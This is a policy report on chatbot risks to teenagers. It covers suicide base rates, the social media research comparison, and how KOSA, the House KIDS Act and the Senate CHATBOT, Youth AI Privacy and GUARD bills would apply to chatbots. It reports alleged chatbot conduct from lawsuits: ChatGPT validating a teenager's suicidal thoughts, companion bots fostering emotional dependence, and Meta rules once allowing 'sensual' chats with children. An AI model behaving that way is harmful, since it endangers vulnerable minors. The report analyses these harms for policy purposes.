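A related worry is that a sympathetic chatbot delays professional help. The RAND-led survey gives a little evidence against this. Young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot for advice, so they may have used the chatbot in addition to professional help. But the survey cannot identify the teenagers who would have seen a doctor if no chatbot had been available.

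### How many deaths to expect if chatbots had no effect

So many teenagers use chatbots that some users would die by suicide even if chatbots neither caused nor prevented any suicides. A rough calculation can estimate how many such deaths to expect.

- About 25.5 million Americans are aged 12 to 17, according to the weights in the RAND-led survey.
- About 70% of them have used a chatbot, judging by Common Sense Media's March figures, which makes about 18 million users.
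- The suicide rate at these ages is roughly 6 per 100,000 a year, a rounded figure based on recent federal death statistics.
- 18,000,000 × 6 ÷ 100,000 = 1,080 deaths a year.

Even if chatbots were harmless, more than a thousand young users would thus die by suicide every year, or about 20 a week. A rate of 5 per 100,000 would still mean 900 deaths, and a rate of 7 would mean 1,260. Among the four million minors who have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, the average rate would mean about 240 deaths a year. The true number is probably higher, since people who seek such advice are more likely to be in distress.

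Investigators will therefore find chatbot conversations on the devices of many teenagers who have died. The content of a conversation can be evidence that the chatbot contributed to the death, but its presence alone is not. The logs in the Setzer and Raine cases can establish a plausible way for the product to do harm, but not whether chatbots raised the yearly total from 1,080 to 1,100 or lowered it to 1,060. A court can decide whether one product contributed to one death without knowing chatbots' effect on the total, but a legislature choosing between a ban and milder rules has more need to know it.

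The number of deaths to which chatbots contributed can't be worked out from lawsuits. Only a handful of the known cases concern the death of an American minor, a tiny fraction of the deaths that would be expected by chance even if chatbots had no effect. But most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody, and a grieving family may never find the conversations or may not want to sue. The true number could be much larger than the number of suits, though some suits may also be wrong to blame a chatbot.

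It would be just as wrong to take comfort from national suicide statistics that show no jump. At the same rate, about 1,530 Americans aged 12 to 17 die by suicide each year, and chance alone typically moves that total by about 40 from one year to the next. If chatbots raised the risk among their users by 5%, they would cause about 54 additional deaths a year, which would be easy to miss, particularly if the rate was already falling for other reasons. Chatbots could also prevent some deaths while causing others, and the total would show only the net effect. Even a visible rise would not prove that chatbots caused it.

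Suicides are too rare for most studies to detect a difference. Researchers who followed 100,000 teenagers for a year would expect about six. They would learn more from studying suicidal thoughts and attempts, which are far more common. In the 2023 federal survey, 9.5% of high school students reported an attempt. Zuromski and colleagues propose sending high-risk adolescents several short questionnaires a day and, with consent, comparing the answers with their chatbot conversations. That could show whether a teenager's mood tends to worsen before or after a long conversation. Companies already hold much of the data, including how often users tap on a suggested crisis line, but outside researchers cannot get it without the companies' cooperation.

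### The comparison with social media

Researchers have had longer to study social media than chatbots. Common Sense Media points out that 73% of American teenagers who were online used social networks by 2009, whereas ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Social media researchers have had time to repeat large surveys, follow children for years and pay people to stop using an app, but they still disagree about the results.

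The average effects of social media and other digital technology on well-being tend to be small. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being (a correlation of about 0.06). In another study, an experiment, adults who left Facebook for four weeks became happier by about 0.09 standard deviations. The National Academies of Sciences concluded in a 2023 report that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the whole population.

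Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge, two psychologists who blame social media for much of the rise in teenage depression, reply that such averages hide stronger links among girls who use it heavily. They also argue that social media changed life for whole peer groups, including teenagers who stayed off it, so comparing users with non-users would miss part of the harm. Their critics answer that depression may lead teenagers to spend more time online. A similar dispute is likely over chatbots, where the surveys already link heavy use with loneliness. More years of similar surveys would probably not resolve it.

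Small average effects do not rule out serious harm to a few users of chatbots or social media. But controlled comparisons are much easier to run on chatbots. Researchers can present the same invented teenager to 18 models, change one detail and compare the replies. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the same experience on several social media platforms, because a feed depends on what other people post and on data that the company holds. A law could require a chatbot to pass a test of its replies before minors use it, even while the effect of chatbots on the suicide rate remains unknown. Such a test would be of little use for a feed, so regulators would have to rely more on design audits and company data.

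## The Kids Online Safety Act and whether it reaches chatbots

KOSA would require social networks and certain other online services to take reasonable care that their design does not harm minors. The Senate version, S. 1748, does not list chatbots among the four kinds of service it covers. It would still apply to Meta AI inside Instagram, because Instagram is a social network. It probably would not apply to ChatGPT, and Character.AI is a close call.

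The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) summarizes the amended text that the Senate Commerce Committee approved on August 5, 2026. For details it omits, such as who may enforce each part, the best guide is the bill as introduced in May 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), though the committee may have changed some of those details.

### From 2022 to the committee vote

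Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced KOSA in February 2022. *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) traces the bill to reporting by the Wall Street Journal and five subcommittee hearings on social media companies. ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022, so the senators had no reason to consider it when they wrote the bill.

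On July 30, 2024, the Senate voted 91–3 for a bill combining KOSA with new privacy rules for children and teenagers. A House committee approved a different version of KOSA that September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024). The full House did not vote on either bill, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced KOSA on May 14, 2025, with the Senate leaders of both parties as cosponsors. EDUCAUSE Review's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act* describes the main revision, a clause meant to stop the government from enforcing the duty of care on the basis of users' protected speech. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that supporters also filed KOSA as an unsuccessful amendment to that year's budget bill. In February 2026, 40 state attorneys general endorsed the Senate version and opposed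 the House version, according to Kelley Drye's *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill*.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, promised parents at a rally in May that he would bring the bill to a vote. The committee approved it three months later by a unanimous voice vote, as CT Mirror (2026) reported. By then the bill had 75 cosponsors.

### What the bill would require

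KOSA defines minors as people under 17 and has some stricter rules for children under 13. Its main provision is a duty of care. A covered platform would have to "exercise reasonable care" when it creates and uses design features, so as to prevent or reduce these harms to minors:

- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behavior
- depression and anxiety, if the symptoms are verifiable and diagnosable and the condition is related to compulsive use
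- patterns of use that indicate compulsive use
- physical violence or online harassment severe enough to disrupt a major part of a minor's life
- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the distribution, sale or use of drugs, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol
- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

The duty applies only where a reasonable person would agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm and that the design feature contributed to it. A design feature is any part of the platform that makes minors use it more often, for longer or more actively. The bill's examples include infinite scroll, notifications, rewards for time spent and filters that alter a user's appearance.

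*Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke of young people in Washington state who died of fentanyl poisoning after getting pills from dealers on Snapchat. To prove a violation in a case like that, the FTC would have to identify a feature that helped dealers reach teenagers, such as suggested contacts, and show that the company had not taken reasonable steps to make it safer.

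The bill's other requirements are more specific.

| Provision | What a platform would have to do |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | Give known minors its most protective settings by default, including limits on contact from other users, on location sharing and on features such as autoplay; let them opt out of personalized recommendations |
| Parental tools | Let parents see privacy settings, restrict purchases, and view and limit time spent; for children under 13, turn the tools on by default and let parents change the settings |
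| Reports of harm | Reply within 10 days, or 21 days if it has fewer than 10 million monthly users; act faster when a minor is in imminent danger |
| Audits | Publish a yearly report based on an independent audit, if it is a large platform that is mainly a forum for users' content |
| Advertising and research | Carry no advertising to known minors for drugs, tobacco, gambling or alcohol; do no market research on children under 13, and none on older minors without parental consent |

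These terms are not always stricter than what companies already do. Under its August settlement with the states, Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. KOSA requires parental tools, but it does not require platforms to show parents a minor's messages or searches.

**Knowledge standard.** The safeguards and parental tools apply when a platform knows that a user is a minor. The Senate bill counts both actual knowledge and knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", and it requires the FTC to publish guidance on what that means. If a chatbot had recorded a user's age as 16, as ChatGPT's memory allegedly did with Adam Raine, the record would be strong evidence that its maker knew the user was a minor. The 2025 text puts no such condition on the duty of care, so a platform could not avoid that duty by knowing little about its users.

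**Enforcement.** The FTC would enforce the whole bill, with the same penalties as for breaking its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. State attorneys general could sue over the safeguards, disclosures and audits. But the 2025 text does not let them enforce the duty of care or rely on a breach of it in a case under state law. It also gives families no private right of action. The states that won the settlement with Meta would therefore depend on the FTC to enforce the duty of care, which is KOSA's strongest provision.

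KOSA as introduced would set minimum federal protections for minors and let states pass stricter ones. It would leave Section 230 unchanged. Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if the president signed it in December 2026, companies would have until June 2028 to comply with most of it.

### Three services and one definition

KOSA's definition of a covered platform takes in four kinds of internet service, provided that minors use them or probably will: online platforms, online video games, messaging applications and video streaming services. An online platform is a public-facing site or app that "predominantly provides a community forum for user-generated content". The Congressional Research Service lists the same kinds of service in its summary of the August text.

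A court would most likely find that KOSA does not cover ChatGPT, which easily meets the condition about minors but doesn't fit any of the four categories well. It is not a community forum, because the company's model writes the replies and usually only one person reads them. The best argument for coverage is that ChatGPT is a messaging application, since people exchange messages with it and the 2025 text doesn't define the term. However, the rest of the bill treats messaging as something between people. For example, one safeguard limits the ability of "other users or visitors" to communicate with a minor. A feature that let several people share one conversation would strengthen the argument, but it would probably have to become a major part of the product.

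Meta AI inside Instagram is a much easier case. Instagram is an online platform, and the duty of care extends to any component of it that increases minors' use, which includes a built-in chatbot that teenagers return to. The chatbot could also count as a "personalized design feature", which the bill defines as an automated system that draws on users' personal data and encourages use. The same reasoning covers Meta AI in WhatsApp, which is a messaging application. Meta's separate app for the assistant would need its own analysis. Unless that app was mainly used for sharing between users, the result would probably be the same as for ChatGPT. A fifteen-year-old could then have a federal safeguard when using Meta AI in Instagram but not in the separate app.

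Whether KOSA covers Character.AI depends on the word "predominantly". Users write many of the characters and publish them for others to talk to, which resembles a forum for user-generated content. But people have mostly used the service for private conversations with the company's model. A court could find the service covered if it focused on the catalogue of characters, but not if it focused on how people spend their time. The case for coverage has become somewhat stronger since the company ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, because creating and sharing content is now a larger part of what it offers them. In Garcia's case, the company compared its chatbot to video game characters, but open-ended conversation doesn't fit KOSA's category of online games well. If KOSA does cover Character.AI, the duty of care would also apply to its chats, since they are part of the platform.

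The Senate Commerce Committee does not seem to have expected KOSA to regulate chatbots in general. In its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Cruz lists social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streamers as the services KOSA covers, then turns "to artificial intelligence" and describes other bills.

Some news coverage has blurred this distinction. Jewish World Review's *online child Safety rules*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, describes the bills as a package that covers OpenAI and Anthropic. That fairly describes the whole package, because the committee approved two chatbot bills on the same day, but it does not mean that either company's chatbot is a covered platform under KOSA.

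### Wording that would cover all three

Congress could close most of the gap by adding "chatbot" to the list of covered platforms. It could use the definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7757* (2026), the House package, which covers AI systems that companies market and offer to the public, that converse with people in ordinary language, and that produce or pick their replies according to what the person enters. ChatGPT, Character.AI and Meta AI all meet this definition, whichever app they appear in.

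Adding one word would not be enough. KOSA's other clauses were written with social networks in mind, and three of them would also need changes.

- **Design features.** The duty of care covers features that increase use. Memory, flattery and a closing invitation to keep talking could all qualify. A dangerous answer to a question about drug doses doesn't obviously make anyone use a chatbot more, so the definition would also have to include the way a chatbot generates its replies.
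- **Requested content.** KOSA does not require a platform to stop a minor from "deliberately and independently searching for, or specifically requesting, content". On a social network, this protects a teenager who looks something up. But nearly everything a chatbot writes is an answer to a request, so its maker could raise this clause against most claims. Congress could keep the clause and exclude instructions for suicide or self-harm from it.
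- **Audits.** The yearly audit applies only to large platforms that are mainly forums for users' content. ChatGPT would escape it unless Congress dropped that condition for chatbots.

With these changes, KOSA would become a common standard for social networks and chatbots.

### What the duty would ask of a chatbot maker

Under such a standard, the FTC would have to connect a particular feature to a harm on KOSA's list and show that the company had not taken reasonable care. Showing that a teenager had used a chatbot and come to harm would not be enough to win a case.

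Foreseeability would often be the easiest part to prove. OpenAI has published its own estimate of suicidal conversations and admitted that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so it could hardly argue that nobody expected a suicidal teenager to use ChatGPT for hours.

Contribution would be harder to prove. Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, but the standard only requires that a reasonable person would agree that the feature was "a contributing factor". Comparative tests such as SAFE-Teen could help. In that test, an added safety instruction greatly reduced failures on emotional dependence, which is good evidence that a company controls this behavior, though it does not show that the behavior harmed a particular child.

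The same test gives some idea of what reasonable care could mean. Adding an instruction for minors' accounts costs little, so a company that left it out would struggle to defend itself. But the instruction did not help chatbots notice indirect signs of suicide risk, so a company might also need to use slower, more expensive models for minors, or have staff review conversations that become more worrying over several weeks. KOSA would leave the FTC and the courts to decide how much of this is reasonable, which would give companies flexibility but not much certainty.

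The list of harms also fits chatbots unevenly. Emotional dependence is not on it, although the FTC could use the item on compulsive use when dependence interferes with sleep, school or friendships, as Sewell Setzer's allegedly did. More surprisingly, the list may also miss sexual role-play. KOSA defines sexual exploitation and abuse by reference to federal crimes such as enticement, child sexual abuse material and trafficking, and a chatbot that carries on a "sensual" conversation with a child, as Meta's internal rules once allowed, may not fit any of them. The bill also protects only people under 17, so it would not have covered Amaurie Lacey, who died at 17.

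### Free speech

Critics of the duty of care argue that it violates the First Amendment. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the bill "a dangerous assault on free speech" in a statement that Liu quotes. He worries that the government would decide which lawful content is dangerous to minors and make platforms responsible for preventing the harm. A company cannot know which post will worsen someone's eating disorder, so it might remove all posts on the subject, including advice on recovery.

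Supporters reply that KOSA regulates products, not speech. One of them, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, argues in *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids' Online Safety Right* that the bill concerns only "how platforms design and operate their products". This argument is convincing for autoplay, which works the same way whatever the video shows. It is less convincing for a recommendation system, because making one safer for a girl with an eating disorder means changing which posts she sees.

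The 2025 clause on users' viewpoints helps only partly. It would stop the FTC from targeting one side of an argument. But a rule that treats all viewpoints equally can still single out a topic, and courts are suspicious of rules that do so.

Courts have blocked or struck down social media laws in Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Nebraska and Virginia, partly because of how the laws defined a platform, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026). If a law exempts certain sites because of what they publish or who writes it, a court may treat the law as a restriction on content and apply a much stricter test. A federal court in Georgia objected that the state's law "would exempt everything from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution to Barstool Sports to Discord". In Arkansas, a court found that an exception for sites without user-generated content favored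 studios and established media over "the Soundcloud artist, the TikTok chef, and the citizen journalist".

Utah's law is more like KOSA because it limited design features that could addict minors to social media. A court blocked it too, again because of its definition. KOSA exempts email, text messaging and some news and sports sites, so it is open to the same challenge. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Roll Call that such exceptions can show that a law is really about particular kinds of content. She thinks the bills in Congress raise the same First Amendment questions as the state laws.

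These rulings are a serious warning about KOSA's definition but weaker evidence about its duty of care, since many of the state laws centered on age checks. A more relevant case for the duty is *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit kept California from enforcing a requirement that companies assess the risk of children encountering harmful material online and plan how to reduce it. KOSA's sponsors can argue that their duty is tied to design features and specific harms. Whether that distinction is enough probably depends on how the FTC enforces the duty, and a case about night-time notifications would be much easier to defend in court than one about recommended posts. The bill also has a severability clause, which is meant to keep the safeguards and parental tools in force if a court strikes down the duty.

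Extending KOSA to chatbots would increase the constitutional risk. A chatbot's main product is text, so a duty that covers its replies is harder to describe as a rule about design alone. The viewpoint clause would not help much, because it refers to users' viewpoints and the company's model writes the replies. Early in Garcia's case, Judge Conway was not prepared to call such replies speech, but another judge could disagree.

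### Age checks

According to its text, KOSA does not require platforms to "implement an age gating or age verification functionality". Critics doubt that this means much in practice. On the technology site Techdirt, Joe Mullin argues that a similar disclaimer in the House version "starts to look hollow" beside the rest of that bill, because companies will check ages to reduce their legal risk.

The Senate bill creates the same incentive. A platform must treat users it knows are minors differently, and the FTC could later argue that the platform ignored obvious signs of a user's age. The Congressional Research Service says some operators might verify ages to make sure they comply, while others might change their service for everyone. Identity checks can burden adults, particularly those who want to read about something sensitive without giving their name.

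KOSA would require more change from some companies than from others. OpenAI already estimates users' ages from their behavior, and Meta's settlement requires it to distinguish children, teenagers and adults within a year. A small discussion forum that has never asked for anyone's age would have to change more. The bill also orders a study of age verification by the device or operating system, which could spare users from proving their age to every service. The study would be due a year after enactment, six months before most of the rules took effect.

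### LGBTQ teenagers

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, worries about who would enforce the duty of care. In a statement after the committee vote, he raised the concern that KOSA could be "weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people" (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He said the danger was greater because the FTC under President Trump was already targeting transgender children.

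The FTC might, for example, claim that videos about gender identity contribute to anxiety among teenagers and ask what a platform had done about it. Even if the agency would lose in court, the platform might stop recommending such videos to avoid the dispute.

KOSA has several protections against this. The FTC would have to show a diagnosable disorder related to compulsive use, it could not base the case on users' viewpoints, and teenagers could still search for the material. The CCDH statement rejects the claim that the bill would harm LGBTQ communities. Only the FTC could enforce the duty, so a hostile state attorney general could not use it, but that would do little to reassure anyone who, like Markey, distrusts the FTC. With these protections, a platform would probably win a lawsuit, but they would do less to keep a cautious company from giving in before it was sued.

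For chatbots, this objection conflicts with a change that would make the duty effective. The clause on requested content would let a chatbot maker escape most claims, but it would also protect a gay teenager who asks a chatbot how to come out to his parents. Removing the clause for chatbots altogether would give companies a reason to refuse such questions. This is a good reason to exclude only instructions for suicide and self-harm from the clause's protection.

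### Where the bill stands in December 2026

After the committee vote, supporters tried to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected on September 30, shortly before the midterm elections, according to *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt* (Ibrahim, 2026). He predicted "a Pandora's box of unintended consequences" and argued that the duty of care would stifle protected speech. The Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024) shows that he had made the same argument in nearly the same words before the 2024 vote.

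Paul can delay the bill but probably cannot defeat it alone. It has 75 cosponsors, and 60 senators can end a filibuster, so Senate leaders could pass it if they were willing to spend several days on it. The House is the bigger obstacle, because the version it passed in June has no duty of care and both chambers must approve the same text before it can go to the president.

No Senate floor vote had been reported by early December. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses. If KOSA lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and the committee would have to approve it again. The sponsors could specify in the new draft whether a chatbot is a covered platform.

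## The House package and the separate Senate chatbot bills

KOSA probably doesn't cover most chatbots, but both chambers of Congress worked on chatbot rules in 2026. The House put its rules in the same bill as its social media rules, the KIDS Act. Senate committees approved three separate chatbot bills: the GUARD Act in April, and the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act in August. None of the four had become law by early December. The House bill would require little of chatbot companies, much less than the Senate bills would. The Senate bills differ from one another on what counts as a chatbot, how long it may retain information about a teenager, and whether minors should have access to some chatbots at all.

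### How the House built its package

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the KIDS Act in March on a party-line vote. At that point it combined 12 bills, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). A guide from Rep. Guthrie's office, *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act*, shows where each bill appears in the act. Title I requires age checks on pornography sites. Title II contains a bill on private messaging, a ban on most market research on minors, and the House version of KOSA. Title III covers online games, and Title IV is the SAFE BOTs Act, the chatbot bill. Most of the other bills order studies or education campaigns.

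In June the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, agreed on a compromise. It added a thirteenth bill, which extends children's privacy law to teenagers, and a registry of companies that sell minors' data. It also changed the package to allow stricter state laws, which the earlier version would have blocked.

The House passed the compromise on June 29 by 267 votes to 117, under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, in this case 256. The bill's last recorded step was on July 13, when the Senate referred the House text to committee.

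Combining the bills gave many members a stake in the result, since each had a bill of their own in the package. It also let a thin chatbot title advance alongside more developed social media rules. Even supporters treated the AI part as unfinished. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, promised in the floor debate to keep working on safer digital spaces, "especially with the rise of artificial intelligence."

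### "Reasonable policies" in place of a duty of care

The House version of KOSA would require platforms to have and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address four kinds of harm to minors: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale or use of drugs and other restricted products, and financial harm from deception. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), this requirement does not impose a duty of care.

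If a video app kept recommending extreme diets to a girl with an eating disorder, the Senate's KOSA would let the FTC ask whether the recommendation feature contributed to her illness and whether the company had taken reasonable care to prevent that. The House version would not, because its list omits eating disorders, along with suicidal behavior, depression, anxiety and compulsive use. Representative Gus Bilirakis, the sponsor of the House version, told the House that it addressed eating disorders and self-harm, but the requirement that the House passed mentions neither.

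The House test is easier to meet even for a harm on both lists, such as drug sales. A company could probably meet it by enforcing a sensible policy, even if one of its features kept connecting teenagers with dealers.

This is the main reason several senators called the package toothless. Blackburn considered the duty of care non-negotiable. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) quotes her warning that without one, "Big Tech companies will maintain the status quo." Cantwell also charged that the bill would help social media companies get lawsuits thrown out, including cases like those they had just lost in New Mexico and California. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, also thought the companies would use the bill to defend themselves in court.

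Guthrie called the bill "an important milestone, not a finish line" and pointed to its default safeguards and tools for parents. Pallone answered the senators more directly, calling the act "a floor, not a ceiling." He said the two sides had written it to let states pass stronger laws, including a duty of care, and to let existing lawsuits against social media and chatbot companies continue. Trahan added that its protections were less likely to be struck down in court. Fifteen children's and medical organizations also supported the package.

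The text supports Pallone's position on lawsuits. The act overrides a state law only where the two conflict, and expressly preserves state contract, tort and product liability law, along with any state law that protects minors more. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta rested on negligence, which is a tort. The New Mexico verdict rested on a consumer protection statute, which the act does not name, so such cases depend a little more on how a court interprets "conflict". The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that courts usually find a conflict when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. A state penalty for misleading parents does not meet either test. Leary's worry is still partly justified, because a company could tell a jury that Congress had considered a duty of care and left it out.

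The House version is also stronger than the Senate's in one respect, because state attorneys general could enforce all of it, whereas only the FTC could enforce the Senate's duty of care. Calling the social media title "toothless" is therefore an exaggeration, since it has real requirements and more officials who could enforce them, though the word fits the chatbot title better.

### What the House would require of chatbots

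Title IV applies when a chatbot company knows, or should have known, that a user is under 17. It contains five requirements:

- The chatbot must not claim to be a licensed professional, unless that is true.
- It must disclose that it is an AI system at the start of the first interaction and whenever the user asks.
- It must give details of a crisis hotline when the user raises suicide.
- After three hours of uninterrupted conversation, it must advise the user to take a break.
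- The company must have reasonable policies to address sexual exploitation and the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol to minors.

Other titles add a four-year federal study of chatbots and minors' mental health, educational material from the FTC, and the new privacy rules, which would require a company to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 14. Roll Call reports that the bill requires new parental controls for chatbots, among other products, but Title IV contains no such controls.

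The largest companies already do much of this. OpenAI has crisis referrals and break reminders, and its parental controls go beyond the bill. The requirements would matter more for smaller companion apps. Brewster and colleagues found that about half of those they examined had no content policy on self-harm, and Title IV would at least require such apps to show minors a hotline number.

But Title IV covers little of the behavior that the lawsuits describe. It has no rule on flattery, emotional dependence or memory. Its definition of sexual exploitation relies on the same federal crimes as the Senate's KOSA, so it may not cover romantic role-play. The break reminder depends on continuous use, so Adam Raine, who allegedly used ChatGPT for several hours a day, would not have seen it if he split that time between the afternoon and the night. Title IV also would not require the short safety instruction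 that, in the SAFE-Teen tests, made chatbots much less likely to encourage emotional dependence.

### The CHATBOT Act: parents in charge

Senators Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff, two Republicans and two Democrats, introduced the CHATBOT Act on April 28. The bill would make parents responsible for deciding how a minor uses a chatbot. The details here come from the April text, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), except where the committee changed them.

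Under the bill, a company that knows a user is under 13 must require a family account, which a parent controls. If it knows the user is between 13 and 17, it must notify a parent and get verifiable consent before the teenager can open an account. The parent can choose a family account or consent to an account without one. If the teenager has no family account, the company must lock several settings at their strictest level, and a parent who wants to relax them must set up a family account. Parents can withdraw consent at any time, and the company must then disable the account.

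A family account lets a parent limit the child's time on the chatbot, block purchases, turn off notifications and rewards, stop the chatbot from writing first, and decide how long it remembers what the child tells it. The parent can also read all of the child's conversations, use tools to analyze them in bulk, and receive an alert if the child tries to get around a control.

These rules would also apply to existing users. Companies would have to close the accounts of users known to be teenagers whose parents had not consented, and delete the teenagers' data. Since many parents don't know that their teenager uses a chatbot, some families would first discuss it when the account was closed.

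The committee's August version added duties about what chatbots say. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and, if the minor has a family account, notify the parents. They would also have to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene material. The committee's descriptions of the duty on suicide differ. Cruz spoke of "facilitating suicidal ideation," while the committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* refers to "materially assisting suicide." The second phrase is narrower. It would cover instructions about methods, but perhaps not ChatGPT's alleged statement to the teenager Adam Raine that many anxious people take comfort in suicidal thoughts.

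The bill applies to a website, service or app whose "primary function" is to provide an open-ended chatbot. It excludes educational products and tools for narrow purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT clearly qualifies, and Character.AI probably does. Instagram has a different primary function, so Meta AI inside Instagram may not be covered unless a court treats it as a separate service. KOSA covers Meta AI in Instagram but probably not ChatGPT. If Congress passed both bills, they would cover most of the market, but under quite different rules. For example, a parent could read what a child told ChatGPT but not what the child told Meta AI in Instagram.

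The committee approved the bill unanimously. The bill has unusually broad support, including from the American Federation of Teachers, the American Counseling Association and the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. *By Empowering Parents and Narrowly Defining the Tools Covered* (2026), from the Association for Competitive Technology, an app industry group, calls the April version "a workable start" but recommends changing its preemption clause to avoid adding to a patchwork of state laws.

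### The Youth AI Privacy Act: less memory and no advertising

Senator Edward Markey's bill puts most of its restrictions on the company and gives parents a much smaller role. The committee started from a substitute text, the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), and amended it. The substitute protects everyone under 18 and covers any company that makes a chatbot available, so it would apply to Meta AI in Instagram.

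The CHATBOT Act bans only advertising based on a minor's personal data, while Markey's bill bans all advertising to minors through chatbots. It also bans recommendations influenced by payment from the seller. Markey is concerned that a chatbot's advice can contain advertising that a teenager is less likely to notice than an advertisement in a feed.

The bill also prohibits several features that encourage use:

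- notifications, apart from the required notices that the chatbot is an AI
- badges and other rewards for time spent
- messages that the chatbot sends without being asked
- signs of human presence, such as typing bubbles

Companies could not build a psychological profile of a minor or train models on a minor's data, except to find and reduce risks to users.

**Memory.** The chatbot could use a minor's personal data in its replies only during the current session. A session would end 12 hours after the user's last message or three days after it began, whichever came first. A minor who chats only at nine each evening would therefore start a new session every night. The chatbot could not extend a session by sending a message. With verifiable consent, a parent could choose longer limits, up to 30 days in total.

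Senators disagreed in committee over the 30-day limit on chatbot memory. Liu reports that Cruz wanted to let parents choose a longer period because memory helps with activities such as learning a language. Cantwell replied that unlimited memory would put children at risk. The committee adopted a modified Cruz amendment, which probably lets parents opt out of the limit. If so, the limit protects children whose parents keep the default, and parents who want a better language tutor can remove the limit without expecting this to affect how attached their child becomes.

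The memory rule could also make a chatbot less safe. The substitute lets companies process a minor's messages to address identified risks, but its separate limit on replies has no exception for this. Read literally, that limit would stop a chatbot from using a minor's mention of self-harm last week to answer more carefully today. It might also stop a company from using the age a child gave at registration to switch on safer replies. Congress could fix both problems by adding one sentence that exempts safety measures.

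The substitute let parents sue companies for violations and seek punitive damages, but the committee removed that right. EPIC, the privacy group that had organized a coalition letter for the bill, still welcomes the vote in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), while acknowledging that the committee weakened other provisions as well. The FTC and, under the substitute, state attorneys general would enforce the bill. Families could still bring injury claims under state law, as the Raines have. The removed right would have let them sue because an app sent a 14-year-old notifications, without having to prove that the notifications caused an illness.

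### The GUARD Act: a ban and an age check

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Senator Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025. It would bar minors from companion chatbots and require chatbot companies to verify their users' ages. As introduced, it would impose criminal fines of up to $100,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that encourages suicide or draws minors into sexual conversations.

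The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended version on April 30, and the bill has been on the Senate's calendar since May 11, according to the legislative tracker CongressDocket. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* mentions a 22–0 committee vote for a Senate bill restricting chatbots for children, which appears to be this one.

The case for a ban is that a companion chatbot's main attraction, a simulated relationship, is also its main risk. Parental settings can limit how long minors use a companion but don't change the kind of relationship it offers. Character.AI has already ended open-ended chat for minors, so a ban is technically possible. But the committee's test of "emotional interaction" could also cover ChatGPT in some conversations, and a cautious company might refuse to discuss feelings with any minor.

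The GUARD Act's other large departure is that it requires age verification. The CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act both state that they do not require age checks, and rely instead on what a company knows or should infer. Under that approach, a company that predicts its users' ages, as OpenAI does, learns about more minors and so takes on more duties than a competitor that doesn't try. The GUARD Act would remove the competitor's advantage by requiring every company to check, but adults would have to prove their age too.

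### The smaller bills

The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a second bill from Senators Curtis and Schiff, would require certain AI companies to build child safety into their products, offer parental settings and submit to independent audits of their safeguards. It would also ban advertising targeted at children and the sale or sharing of their data. Sen. Curtis's office says that Cruz included several of the bill's ideas in the CHATBOT Act. That may explain why the committee did not vote on the SAFE KIDS Act in August.

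Senators Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, have sponsored another chatbot bill, which was also not among the bills the committee approved that day. But the committee adopted two of Kim's amendments to the CHATBOT Act. It also approved the Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act, which requires a study of AI toys and a joint plan from two federal agencies.

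### The main bills side by side

The table describes the KIDS Act as the House passed it and the GUARD Act as introduced. The CHATBOT column combines the April text with the committee's August additions. The Youth AI Privacy column describes the substitute, with the change to private lawsuits.

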